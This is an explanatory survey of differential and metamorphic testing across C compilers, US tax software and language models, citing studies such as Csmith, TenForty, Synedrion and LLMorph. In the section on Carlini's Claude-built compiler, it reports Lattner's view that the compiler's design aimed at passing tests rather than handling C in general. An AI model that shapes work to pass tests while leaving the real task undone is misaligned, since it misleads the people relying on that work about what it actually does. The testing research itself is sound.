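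A program that runs can still break the rules of C, for instance by shifting a number by more places than it has. When two compilers disagreed, McKeeman's system generated the same program again with a check around every arithmetic operation, and discarded the test if a check failed. For the remaining disagreements, it repeatedly removed a statement or simplified an expression, keeping each change only if the compilers still disagreed. This could take 10,000 compilations, but it typically reduced a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few.

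Developers did not welcome bug reports based on random programs. A typical reply was "Nobody would do that." McKeeman concluded that the method suits software with few known bugs, whose developers have time for new ones.

### Csmith

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, described a generator, Csmith, that avoids rule-breaking programs from the start. A test has five steps:

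1. Csmith builds a random program piece by piece from a grammar of C. It checks each new piece for safety and discards any that fails.
2. It adds code that combines the final values of the program's global variables into one number, a checksum, and prints it.
3. A script compiles the program with several compilers, usually at several levels of optimisation, the rewriting that makes compiled programs faster or smaller.
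4. The script runs the results and compares the checksums. About a tenth of the programs never finish, so it sets a time limit.
5. If the checksums differ, the compilers in the minority come under suspicion. A person reduces the program to a few lines and confirms the error before reporting it.

Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code are there to give every test program a single meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and a compiler may do anything with a program that exhibits one of them. Suppose x holds the largest value that fits in its type, 2,147,483,647, and a program prints whether x + 1 > x. One compiler performs the addition, which wraps round to −2,147,483,648, and the program prints 0 for false. Another simplifies the comparison to "always true" without doing the addition, and it prints 1. Both compilers conform to the standard, so reporting this difference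 as a bug would be a false alarm.

Csmith prevents this by putting arithmetic that might overflow inside functions that check the operands first. It also has to deal with 52 unspecified behaviours, where the standard lets the compiler choose, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated. Other freedoms are too pervasive to avoid, such as the size of an ordinary integer, which the standard doesn't fix. Yang and colleagues therefore compared compilers only when they produced code for processors with the same integer sizes.

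Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers in three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers ranked 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to block a release. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, miscompiled a five-line function, which then treated 1 as greater than 255. Yang and colleagues estimated the cost at less than $1,000 a bug, including salaries and machines.

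They also looked for the common-mode failures that Knight and Leveson had found in the Launch Interceptor Program, but never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They hypothesize that most compiler bugs arise while the compiler rewrites its internal version of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. Knight and Leveson's students, by contrast, all had to solve the same geometry problems. The compiler comparison could not have revealed an error that every compiler shared, and it covered only the parts of C that Csmith generated, which did not include strings or floating-point numbers.

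Csmith exposed wrong results from the unproved parts of CompCert, a compiler whose central parts have a machine-checked proof of correctness. After the developers fixed these and extended the proof, about six years of processor time spent testing the development version produced no wrong results. This supports the proof. It also suggests that Csmith raises few false alarms, because if it often generated ambiguous programs, even a correct compiler would have looked faulty.

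A long run without failures is weaker evidence of correctness for a compiler that has not been proved correct. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that other methods still found many bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had apparently stopped finding them. A generator favours some kinds of program and eventually exhausts the bugs those programs can trigger. RISE, a collaboration on software for RISC-V processors, therefore runs both Csmith and a newer generator, YARPGen, continuously against GCC.

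### Equivalence modulo inputs: testing with one compiler

Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, replaced the second compiler with a second version of the test program. Two programs P and Q are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I. They may behave differently on any other input. If C is a correct compiler, then

C(P)(i) = C(Q)(i) for every i in I.

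This is a metamorphic relation with P as the source input and Q as the follow-up input. The simplest way to make Q is to run P, record which lines the run never reaches, and delete some of them. Take this five-line program:

```
read n
total = 3 * n
if n > 100:
    total = total - 50
print total
```

For the input 4, the program prints 12 and never reaches the fourth line. Deleting that line must not change the output for 4, so if the compiled variant prints anything but 12, the compiler has a bug. The tester can't use the input 200 for this comparison, because deleting the line changes the output from 550 to 600.

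The deletion makes a good test because the compiler has to translate the program for every possible n. Without the fourth line, it can remove the comparison with 100 and may combine the remaining lines differently. In *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, John Regehr, one of Csmith's authors, contrasts this with changing x to x + 0, which an optimiser undoes.

In one case, Le and colleagues started from a program in GCC's own test collection that every compiler they tried handled correctly. It contained ten checks that would stop the program if a value was wrong, but none ever did. Their tool, Orion, removed the stop instruction from five of them. This made the function containing the checks short enough for Clang to copy into the code that called it, where two optimisations conflicted. One combined three single-byte values into a four-byte read. The other treated that read as undefined,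 because it went one byte past the values, and left out the instructions that set them.

In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports on GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 as separate bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the 147, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, and the rest caused crashes or very slow compilation. In *Testing compiler reliability using Csmith*, a discussion among LLVM developers, the group later reported a total of 1,602 bugs in the two compilers, of which 1,007 had been fixed.

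Orion needed only about 1,500 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Csmith. All but four of the 195 reports came from variants of Csmith programs, which averaged 4,590 lines, including 1,327 that were never executed. Csmith also supplied programs free of undefined behaviour. The relation raises false alarms on programs that contain it.

Testing with only one compiler also misses errors that it makes consistently. The GCC version that treated 1 as greater than 255 did so at every level of optimisation. Deleting unexecuted lines elsewhere in a program would probably not affect this error, so the original and the variant would give the same wrong answer. Comparing the results with a second compiler's would expose the error.

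### A compiler written by Claude, with GCC as the reference

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used 16 agents running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model to write a C compiler from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) reports that the work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites and could build a working Linux kernel. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and their feedback, because agents working alone will solve the wrong problem if the tests are faulty.

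While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Compiling the kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by treating GCC as correct. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by Claude's compiler. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again.

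Suppose Claude's compiler has compiled 64 files in a broken kernel and exactly one of them is at fault. If the kernel works after GCC recompiles 32 of them, the bad file is among those 32; otherwise it is among the other 32. Halving the suspect files this way six times leaves one. Each agent started from a different random selection of files, so the agents could find and fix different bugs at the same time.

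The search fails when a fault involves two files. Carlini found pairs that worked when Claude's compiler handled either file alone but failed when it handled both. If a split separates such a pair, the kernel works in both tests, so the search identifies neither file as a cause. Finding these pairs took delta debugging, a more systematic search for the smallest set of parts that still produces a failure.

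Faults were detected here by checking whether the kernel worked, although Carlini calls GCC an oracle. GCC supplied files that the agents could rule out as the cause. The method could therefore find only faults that broke the kernel, and a working kernel is little evidence of how fast the compiled code is. Even with all its optimisations on, Claude's compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of its own off. The kernel also consists of C that GCC accepts, so building it does not test whether a compiler rejects incorrect programs. *An LLM generated C compiler*, a 2026 post to a mailing list on system safety, reports that Claude's compiler detects incorrect C very poorly and that at least one of its optimisations does nothing.

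Carlini lists several unfinished parts. The compiler cannot produce 16-bit code small enough to start Linux on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs. Its output was more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so it calls GCC for that step. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Some projects would not compile, and new features often broke old ones. The project's description, *Claude's C Compiler*, lists a working assembler and linker but advises against using the code because nobody has validated it.

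Random programs soon exposed bugs that the test suites had missed. Regehr (2026) cites the project's issue tracker, where the compiler produced wrong code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, reduced each failing program to a few lines, and had OpenAI's coding agent Codex fix the bug. After 11 fixes, the compiler produced no wrong code for about 200,000 programs from each generator. If the true failure rate were above about 15 in a million, 200,000 independent tests would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of showing a failure. That bound applies only to programs like those the generators write. Codex went badly wrong once, on a program to which Regehr had accidentally introduced undefined behaviour while reducing it, and Regehr discarded the attempted repair.

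Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, had predicted that the compiler would not work well beyond its tests. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he saw design choices aimed at passing tests rather than handling C in general. The early failures support his view, but Regehr's 11 repairs suggest the design was sound enough to correct, at least for the part of C that the two generators cover.

### When there is no reference, or no single right answer

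Carlini could blame Claude's compiler for every failure because GCC had been in use for decades. If both compilers had been equally doubtful, any of the files could have been at fault when the kernel broke. A vote among three compilers would miss mistakes that most of them shared. Regehr describes most of the 11 bugs as the kind that come from not reading the standard carefully, and several compilers written by similar models might well share such misreadings. Lattner says Claude's training data clearly included the code of GCC and LLVM, so Claude's compiler may also have inherited errors from the systems a tester would compare it with.

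A tester without a reference can use equivalence modulo inputs, or a generator like YARPGen, which works out in advance what each of its programs should print. Models can also read the compiler's code and look for mistakes. Lebar tried both random testing and reading in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (2026). In three days, a random tester written by AI agents found 40 programs that NVIDIA's low-level compiler demonstrably translated wrongly. Agents reading LLVM's code for AMD graphics processors reported a bug every four minutes, including kinds that random testing would rarely reach, but some of the reports were mistaken. The reading cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, before anyone had checked most of the reports. Days later, Lebar estimated that a newer model had cut the cost per serious bug to roughly a fifth.

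When two different outputs are both acceptable, even a trusted reference does not settle the disagreement. This can happen in C with floating-point arithmetic. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An optimiser allowed to reorder additions may produce either. McKeeman avoided such false alarms by printing only a few significant digits. With three digits, both results become 0.600, but so does a wrong answer of 0.6001. Le and colleagues left floating-point programs for later work because they first had to define when two results count as equivalent.

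When outputs are numbers, a tester can choose a tolerance and state which errors it will hide. A numerical tolerance doesn't help when two patches both fix a reported bug but behave differently on an input not covered by the report.

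## US income tax software: turning legal rules into relations between taxpayers

No program for calculating US income tax can be treated as correct in the way Carlini could treat the GCC compiler. The law usually fixes a single right figure given all the facts about a taxpayer, but somebody has to work it out. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) note in *TaxCalcBench* that neither the federal Internal Revenue Service (IRS) nor the states supply an answer key. Federal and state rules fill more than 75,000 pages of English, and one entry, such as filing status, can affect thousands of later calculations. Only about a dozen tax calculation engines have ever existed.

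Anyone who tests tax software against correct answers has to pay for those answers. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) cites an IRS estimate that the average American spends $270 and 13 hours on filing. At that price, 36,000 test returns would cost nearly $10 million. Real returns are a poor substitute because they are private and may contain errors.

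### Similar taxpayers, similar tax

Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, proposed comparing taxpayers with each other instead. They justify this by the legal doctrine of precedent, which requires similar cases to receive similar rulings. For income tax, mostly statutes and IRS instructions determine which differences between two people matter, since the doctrine alone does not. The team worked with legal and tax experts and took its relations from IRS publications.

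One such rule gives taxpayers aged 65 or over a larger standard deduction, the amount that people may subtract from their income without listing expenses. Let x and y be two taxpayers, each described by the entries on a tax form. Let F(x) be the result of x's return, which is positive for a refund and negative for a payment due. The notation x ≡_age y means that x and y have the same entries in every field except possibly age. The relation is

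∀x, y: (x ≡_age y) ∧ (x.age ≥ y.age) ⇒ F(x) ≥ F(y).

In words, if two people differ only in age, the older one must do at least as well as the younger one.

This relation does not always hold under the law. The earned income tax credit is a benefit for people with low earnings, and in 2020 workers without children could claim it only from age 25 to 64. Such a worker could lose up to $538 on turning 65, and the larger deduction did not help someone who earned too little to owe tax. A correct program that calculated the credit from the taxpayer's age would therefore violate the relation. The problem does not arise in OpenTaxSolver, the free program that Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested, because users enter the credit themselves and both taxpayers in a pair have the same entry.

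### Two taxpayers and one credit

The earned income credit goes on line 27 of the main tax form, Form 1040. In 2020, married people who filed separately from their spouses could not claim it. The third relation in the study encodes this rule:

∀x, y: (x.status = separate) ∧ (x ≡_L27 y) ∧ (x.L27 > 0) ∧ (y.L27 = 0) ⇒ F(x) = F(y).

Suppose Dana and Robin are both married and file separately for 2020. Their returns are identical except on line 27, where Dana enters $500 and Robin enters nothing. Neither qualifies for the credit, so the program should ignore Dana's entry. If it calculates a refund of $300 for Robin and $800 for Dana, it has given Dana a credit that the law does not allow. The tester can prove this without knowing whether $300 is the right refund for Robin.

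Some relations compare four taxpayers. For married couples who file jointly, the education credit shrinks as income rises from $160,000 to $180,000. Raising the claim from zero to $1,000 should therefore help a couple with an income of $150,000 at least as much as it helps one with $170,000. The tester calculates each couple's return with and without the claim, then compares the two gains.

### What TenForty found in OpenTaxSolver

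Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues wrote 16 relations for tax year 2020. They cover age and disability, three credits (earned income, child and education), and itemised deductions, which are expenses that a taxpayer may list instead of taking the standard deduction. The team then adapted the relations to 2018, 2019 and 2021, except one that they could not test on the two older versions of the program.

Their tool, TenForty, randomly alters a starting taxpayer's details to make the source input, then alters that to make the follow-up input. It records a failure if the results violate the relation by more than $1, and continues the search from the worst violation so far. If 90 follow-ups in a row pass, it moves on. If fewer than 95 per cent of a source input's follow-ups pass, the chance of 90 passing in a row is less than 1 per cent, since 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099.

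TenForty tested each relation in ten 15-minute runs, averaging about 15,000 to 38,000 cases per run. The 2018 and 2019 versions of OpenTaxSolver violated none of the relations. The 2020 version violated seven and the 2021 version six.

| Relation | Failures, 2020 version | Failures, 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Separate filers gain nothing from an earned income credit entry (2021: they lose nothing) | 16,381 of 19,936 | 0 of 32,343 |
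| 4. Couples above the income limit gain nothing from that entry | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 |
| 9. Separate filers gain nothing from an education credit entry | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 |
| 10. Couples with $180,000 or more gain nothing from that entry | 18,166 of 18,193 | 16,494 of 16,528 |
| 11. For couples with up to $160,000, a larger education credit never hurts | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 |
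| 13. Medical expenses up to 7.5 per cent of income change nothing | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 |
| 16. Itemising never hurts a couple whose expenses exceed the standard deduction | 10 of 36,235 | 8 of 32,363 |

To explain the failures, TenForty fits a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that separates failed cases from passed ones. Each case contains the entries of a pair of taxpayers. According to the tree for relation 13, the program failed when medical expenses exceeded $13,487 and the taxpayer had chosen to itemise. A second set of trees uses a record of which lines of code ran. For relation 11, these trees pointed to lines 340 and 423 of the program.

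Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found three kinds of fault. The most serious was a missing eligibility check, which let ineligible people receive the earned income and education credits. A user who had read the instructions would have left those lines empty, but many people use tax software so that they don't have to know such rules. They also have to pay for its mistakes. In *Langley v. Commissioner* (2013), the Tax Court rejected accidental misuse of tax software as a defence against penalties.

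The second kind appeared in a few cases where the calculated result was close to zero, and Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues attribute it to rounding. The third involved an option, available from 2020, to choose between itemising and the standard deduction. The program seems to have let some users who itemised deduct medical expenses that did not qualify. Both explanations are conjectures based on the decision trees.

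### When the law changes

A metamorphic relation drawn from a statute is valid only while the statute stays the same. Starting in 2021, some separated spouses who lived with a child could claim the earned income credit while filing separately. If Dana qualified under the new rule, an extra $500 would be correct, but a tester still using the 2020 relation would wrongly flag it as an error.

For 2021, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues therefore changed F(x) = F(y) to F(x) ≥ F(y), so that claiming the credit could help a separate filer but not hurt them. OpenTaxSolver passed every test of the new relation, although its developers had not added the missing check. The new relation is weaker than the law, because separate filers who still lived with their spouse remained ineligible, and a program would still pass if it gave them the credit. An exact relation would need to include the couple's living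 arrangements.

*Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) shows how the formulas have to change as income limits change each year. Relation 4 uses the limit for couples filing jointly with at least three children, which was $56,844 in 2020 and $57,414 in 2021. A tester using the 2020 limit for 2021 would report an error when a program correctly paid the credit to a couple with three children and an income of $57,000. For a childless couple, the 2020 limit was only $21,710, so relation 4 would not detect a program that wrongly paid the credit to a childless couple earning $40,000 that year.

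### Tax programs written by language models

Developers must update tax software every year, and language models can draft the new code. In *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, Gogani-Khiabani, Dewangan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write parts of the 2021 tax calculation, with or without the 2020 code to start from. A model wrote ten programs for each task, and the researchers ranked them partly by their similarity to reference material and partly by how often their output matched the majority's.

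The majority was often wrong. When the models updated the code for tax brackets and standard deductions, each model's four top-ranked programs agreed with the majority on every test, but GPT-4's were right on only 51 of 100 cases and GPT-3.5's on 21. Without the 2020 code, GPT-3.5's top four still agreed every time and were right on one case in 100. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models do much better.

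The researchers planned to check the best candidates with metamorphic relations but had not yet implemented this check. It would not necessarily have found the errors. For example, one faulty program may have counted the extra deduction for blind taxpayers twice. That program would still satisfy the relation that a blind person must do at least as well as an otherwise identical sighted person, because deducting twice only makes the blind person better off.

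The same group's next system, Synedrion, uses metamorphic relations while it writes the code. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among five agents. One turns IRS text into structured rules, two write Python functions, and a senior agent reviews them. The fifth tests the functions with the relations and reports violations to the senior agent, which repairs the code.

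Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues noticed that comparing two taxpayers misses errors that affect both in the same way. Under the brackets in their example, a single person with a taxable income of $20,000 owes 10 per cent on the first $11,600 and 12 per cent on the rest, or $2,168. A faulty program that charges everyone a flat 12 per cent gives $2,400. The program still charges people with higher incomes more, so it satisfies the relation that tax must never fall as income rises.

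Synedrion therefore also compares rates of change across three incomes. In 2021 the rate for a single person rose from 12 to 22 per cent at $40,525. Between $35,000 and $40,525, each extra dollar adds 12 cents of tax. Between $35,000 and $48,000, the average is

(5,525 × 0.12 + 7,475 × 0.22) / 13,000 = 0.1775,

or nearly 18 cents. The test requires the second figure to be larger than the first, and a flat tax fails because both are 12 cents. But a program that charged 30 per cent above the threshold instead of 22 would pass. Two other tests check that a credit grows at a steady rate where it should, and that it stops growing at its maximum.

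Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues evaluated the programs on six tasks against ten reference functions they wrote by hand for 2021. The hardest task was calculating the tax on withdrawals from pensions and retirement accounts. The table shows the percentage of that task's tests passed by the worst of ten generated programs.

| Model | Model alone, with step-by-step prompts | Agents, no relations | Agents, pairwise relations | Agents, rates of change |
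|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 45 | 55 | 69 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 72 | 83 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 78 | 86 | 93 |

Dividing the work among agents helped more than the relations did, though adding the relations improved every model's results further. On this task, the rate-of-change tests also raised the amount of text the models read and wrote from about 111,000 to 450,000 tokens (word fragments). Some of the gain may come from the extra rounds of revision rather than from the relations themselves.

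### Models that calculate returns directly

A model can also fill in the return itself. Bock and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 51 fairly simple federal returns, for which tax software analysts had prepared the correct results by hand. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right on 32 per cent of the returns.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, used the same benchmark for tax year 2025. GPT-6 completed 38 per cent of returns correctly without web search and 66 per cent with it, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 40 and 64 per cent. Both models did better than without web search when they translated the forms and instructions into a program and ran it. GPT-6's program got 95 per cent of returns right at the first attempt, and Opus 5.5's got 52.5 per cent. The percentages suggest that the number of returns differed (38 per cent is 19 out of 50, and 95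 per cent is 38 out of 40), so the comparison is not exact.

Han and colleagues then repaired the programs using worked returns from OpenTaxSolver. Their system compares the value in each box of a form with the expected value and has the model rewrite any function that gives a different one. This raised GPT-6's program to 100 per cent on the benchmark returns, which the system had not used for repairs. For Opus 5.5, box-by-box repair reached 85 per cent, while ordinary debugging of the whole program reached 95 per cent.

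The benchmark returns exercise only 73 per cent of the program's branches, so even a perfect score leaves the other 27 per cent unchecked. The reference code can also be wrong. Han and colleagues compared 50 functions written by Opus 5.5 with the reference versions and formally proved 43 of them equivalent. The other seven each gave a different result on at least one input. The model was wrong in six of these cases. In the seventh, the reference code used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers, where the IRS instructions specify $200,000.

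Testers could use metamorphic relations to check the remaining branches without more worked returns, and could focus on rules that models get wrong. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found that Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. Relation 13 covers part of that rule. However, a model that calculates directly may give different answers to the same question, so a violation may come from that variation rather than from the changed entry.

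In the 2025 tests, models often calculated tax from the bracket percentages when they should have used the IRS tax table, which is required for taxable incomes below $100,000 and has $50 steps. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income in 2024, the percentages give $2,789 and the table gives $2,792. A relation that only requires tax to rise with income would miss this error. A stricter relation requires two people with the same filing status and taxable incomes within the same $50 step to owe the same tax. The percentages violate it because they give $2,794 at $26,040.

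### The limits of comparing taxpayers

To write that stricter relation, the tester has to know that the table exists and when it applies. Language models can help, but Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues found it hard to get them to write relations in formal logic. For Synedrion, the researchers instead defined three patterns, had a testing agent choose the test values, and checked a sample by hand. A model that misreads the law can write the same mistake into both the tax program and its tests.

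Some errors pass almost any test that compares people. Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic examined a Pennsylvania website that tells families which public benefits they may qualify for. The website rejected every test household for subsidised child care, although at least 4.6 per cent were potentially eligible. A program that rejects everyone still passes a test that a poorer family must do at least as well as a richer one. Escher and Banovic found the error by writing their own version of the program from the state's handbooks, as a pseudo-oracle, and comparing its results with the website's.

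Relations also become vague where the law depends on judgment. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which tests models on corporate tax research, reports a top score of 88 per cent for calculations but at most 74 per cent for determining which rules and rulings apply. TenForty starts after that step, with fields that somebody has already filled in.

A self-employed consultant may deduct the air fare for a trip within the United States only if the trip was primarily for business, which depends on the circumstances. A tester can check that adding a day of client meetings never makes a deductible fare non-deductible. But a program that allowed every fare, or none, would pass this test.

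## Half a million metamorphic tests of language models

Tax law determines how two taxpayers' results must be related, but metamorphic relations for ordinary language depend on looser judgments about meaning. Cho and colleagues examined how well these relations find errors.

They first searched for publications that apply metamorphic testing to systems that process language. They kept 44 of 1,024 papers, all from 2018 or later, and catalogued 191 relations from them for 24 kinds of task. In most of the relations, the output should stay the same after a harmless change, such as a typing error, a paraphrase or an irrelevant extra sentence. In the next most common kind, the output should differ.

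The team built 36 of the relations into a tool called LLMorph and applied them to four tasks:

- answering a question from a supplied passage
- natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither
- sentiment analysis, which means scoring how positive a text is
- relation extraction, which means naming the relation between two people or things in a text

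For each task, the researchers drew 1,000 examples from an existing labelled collection. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. Each test group consisted of a source input and its follow-up, or occasionally several follow-ups. The outputs violated the relation being tested in 18 per cent of the 561,267 groups. The rate was 14 per cent for GPT-4 and 21 per cent for Hermes 2, and it ranged from almost zero to 80 per cent depending on the relation.

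### A paraphrase and a negation

In one test GPT-4 had to decide whether a man who was playing was also performing. It answered "neutral", which is correct, because he could have been playing at home. Hermes 2 then paraphrased the input, and GPT-4 answered "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows. The relation is

x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁ ⇒ f(x₁) = f(x₂),

so the two answers prove an error, provided that the paraphrase kept the meaning. The models violated this relation in 17 per cent of groups.

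Under the negation relation, negating the input should change the model's answer. Suppose a model scores the review "The ending makes sense" and then "The ending does not make sense". If both get the same score, at least one score is wrong. The models failed this test in 27 per cent of groups. The test is weak, however, because a model also passes if it scores the second review far above the first.

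LLMorph checks for an exact match on inference tasks, which have three fixed labels. It treats two numerical scores as equal if they are within 0.1 of each other. For free text, a small language model turns the two answers into lists of numbers, u and v, and the tool calculates their cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Answers count as the same above 0.8 and as different below 0.4. Cho and colleagues read a preliminary sample and chose thresholds that caught 75 per cent of the real faults in it.

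### Most wrong answers stay wrong

The examples had labels, so the team could compare each metamorphic verdict with whether the source answer was correct. The table gives approximate shares of all test groups, which add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in 27 + 10 = 37 per cent of groups. The check flagged 10 of every 37 wrong answers, or 27 per cent. A pass is very weak evidence that the source answer is correct, because 27 in 80 of the groups that satisfied their relation had a wrong one. That is 34 per cent, compared with 37 per cent of all groups.

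The alteration usually leaves the cause of the error in place. A model that misreads a passage will probably misread it again when a typo is added to the question. This common-mode failure between two runs of one model makes both answers wrong in the same way, so a metamorphic relation that only compares them with each other still holds.

The share of errors caught was about 3 in 24 for question answering, 6 in 29 for inference and 5 in 18 for sentiment. It was highest for relation extraction, at 30 in 87, but the labels for that task are unreliable because the collection often lists several valid relations for a pair, and the team picked one at random as the correct answer. The check caught a smaller share of GPT-4's errors (5 in 26) than of Hermes 2's (10 in 36).

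Cho and colleagues present the 11 per cent of groups with a correct source answer and a violated relation as faults that labels miss, but some of these are false alarms. When a relation expects the same answer to both inputs, the source label also applies to the follow-up input, so a tester with labels could check the second answer directly. Metamorphic testing is therefore more useful on unlabelled text.

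### What the false alarms were

To find out how many violations were real faults, the team read up to three for each combination of model, task and relation. The paper gives the total as 967 in one place and 937 in another. About 62 per cent were real faults and the rest were false alarms. The sample took no more violations from a relation with thousands than from one with a handful, so 62 per cent is an average over combinations, not the share of real faults among all violations. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), a later description of the tool, puts the share of false alarms at between 0 and 70 per cent, depending on the relation and task.

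The most common cause of false alarms was altering the input too much or too little. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a model could reasonably fail to answer. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise the review's score. A negation can change too little. If it falls on a sentence irrelevant to the question, the right answer stays the same, and the test wrongly reports a fault.

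Other false alarms came from how the outputs were compared. In question answering, 31 per cent of them arose because the similarity score did not match "unknown" with another way of saying that the passage gives no answer. In relation extraction, 24 per cent arose because two different answers were both right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Inference, with its three fixed labels, had no false alarms of this kind.

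Earlier metamorphic tests of language software had similar problems. For translation, up to 57 per cent of alarms were reported to be false. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) therefore recommends using the relations to monitor changes. A company can run the same tests whenever it changes its model or prompt and investigate if the failure rate rises. False alarms from badly altered inputs should stay roughly constant between runs, but those from comparing outputs may not. A new model that writes "The passage does not say" instead of "unknown" could raise the failure rate without being less accurate.

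### Running the failed tests again

To check whether the violations had happened by chance in a single run, Cho and colleagues ran each of the 99,099 failed groups nine more times. Of these, 62 per cent failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28 per cent failed in all ten. The team concluded that randomness is not a major concern.

That conclusion is somewhat generous, because more than a third of the groups failed in half of the runs or fewer, and the team did not re-run the groups that had passed, some of which might have failed if run again. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* and observed that many researchers run each test only once or a few times. They recommend repeating every test group and applying a significance test to the violations.

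Repeating a test does not separate real faults from false alarms. In the hand-checked sample, 21 per cent of the real faults and 23 per cent of the false alarms appeared in all ten runs. The figure was 46 per cent for false alarms caused by a bad alteration, because the input was just as bad in every run. False alarms caused by the comparison were much less persistent, because the model often worded its answer differently the next time.

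### Newer models

The three models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer errors, but they still repeat most of them when the wording changes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, with three variants of each, and scored how far the answers agreed. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213, or 60 per cent, had an agreement score of at least 0.8. In 77.7 per cent of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer every time.

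A tester who discarded every answer below 0.8 would catch 40 per cent of the errors. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, the tester would discard 801 wrong answers and 1,577 correct ones, and the error rate would fall from 8.7 per cent to 5.8 per cent among the answers kept.

One of the ten alterations was negation, which should change the answer. Zhang and colleagues' score counts identical answers as agreement even here, and in 85.7 per cent of the high-agreement errors under negation, the answers were all identical. A metamorphic relation that requires the answer to change would flag all of these. A negation test can therefore catch a wrong answer that stays the same under every paraphrase.

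How well models handle negation depends heavily on the question. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote and hand-checked 350 families of short logic questions, each with a base question and four reformulations. When a negation turned "Is the ground wet?" into "Is the ground not wet?", the models answered both versions correctly in 92 to 99 per cent of families. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked for names and objects instead, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among the cases each model had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 per cent. In the remaining cases, the model repeated its first answer, the equivalent of saying "Madrid" to both questions. The first answer was right in all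 these cases, so the errors come from mishandling "not" rather than from missing factual knowledge.

Gu and Chen also show that an accurate model can be inconsistent. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the base questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3 per cent of families. The hardest version was the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Setting the model to reason for longer raised the 60.3 per cent to 85.4, though even the larger GPT-5.4 scored only 86.6 per cent with the same setting.

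### Have false alarms fallen?

Recent studies have mostly tried to reduce false alarms by checking the altered input before using it.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, kept a paraphrase only if one model classified it as asking for the same information and another classified the two versions as implying each other. People read about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed that both versions asked the same thing in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. This filtering largely removed false alarms caused by paraphrases that changed the question's meaning, but the 13 models tested, which included GPT-4.1, were still unstable. Up to 23 per cent of individual questions changed between right and wrong when paraphrased, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out, so a model's overall accuracy typically changed by 5 points or less.

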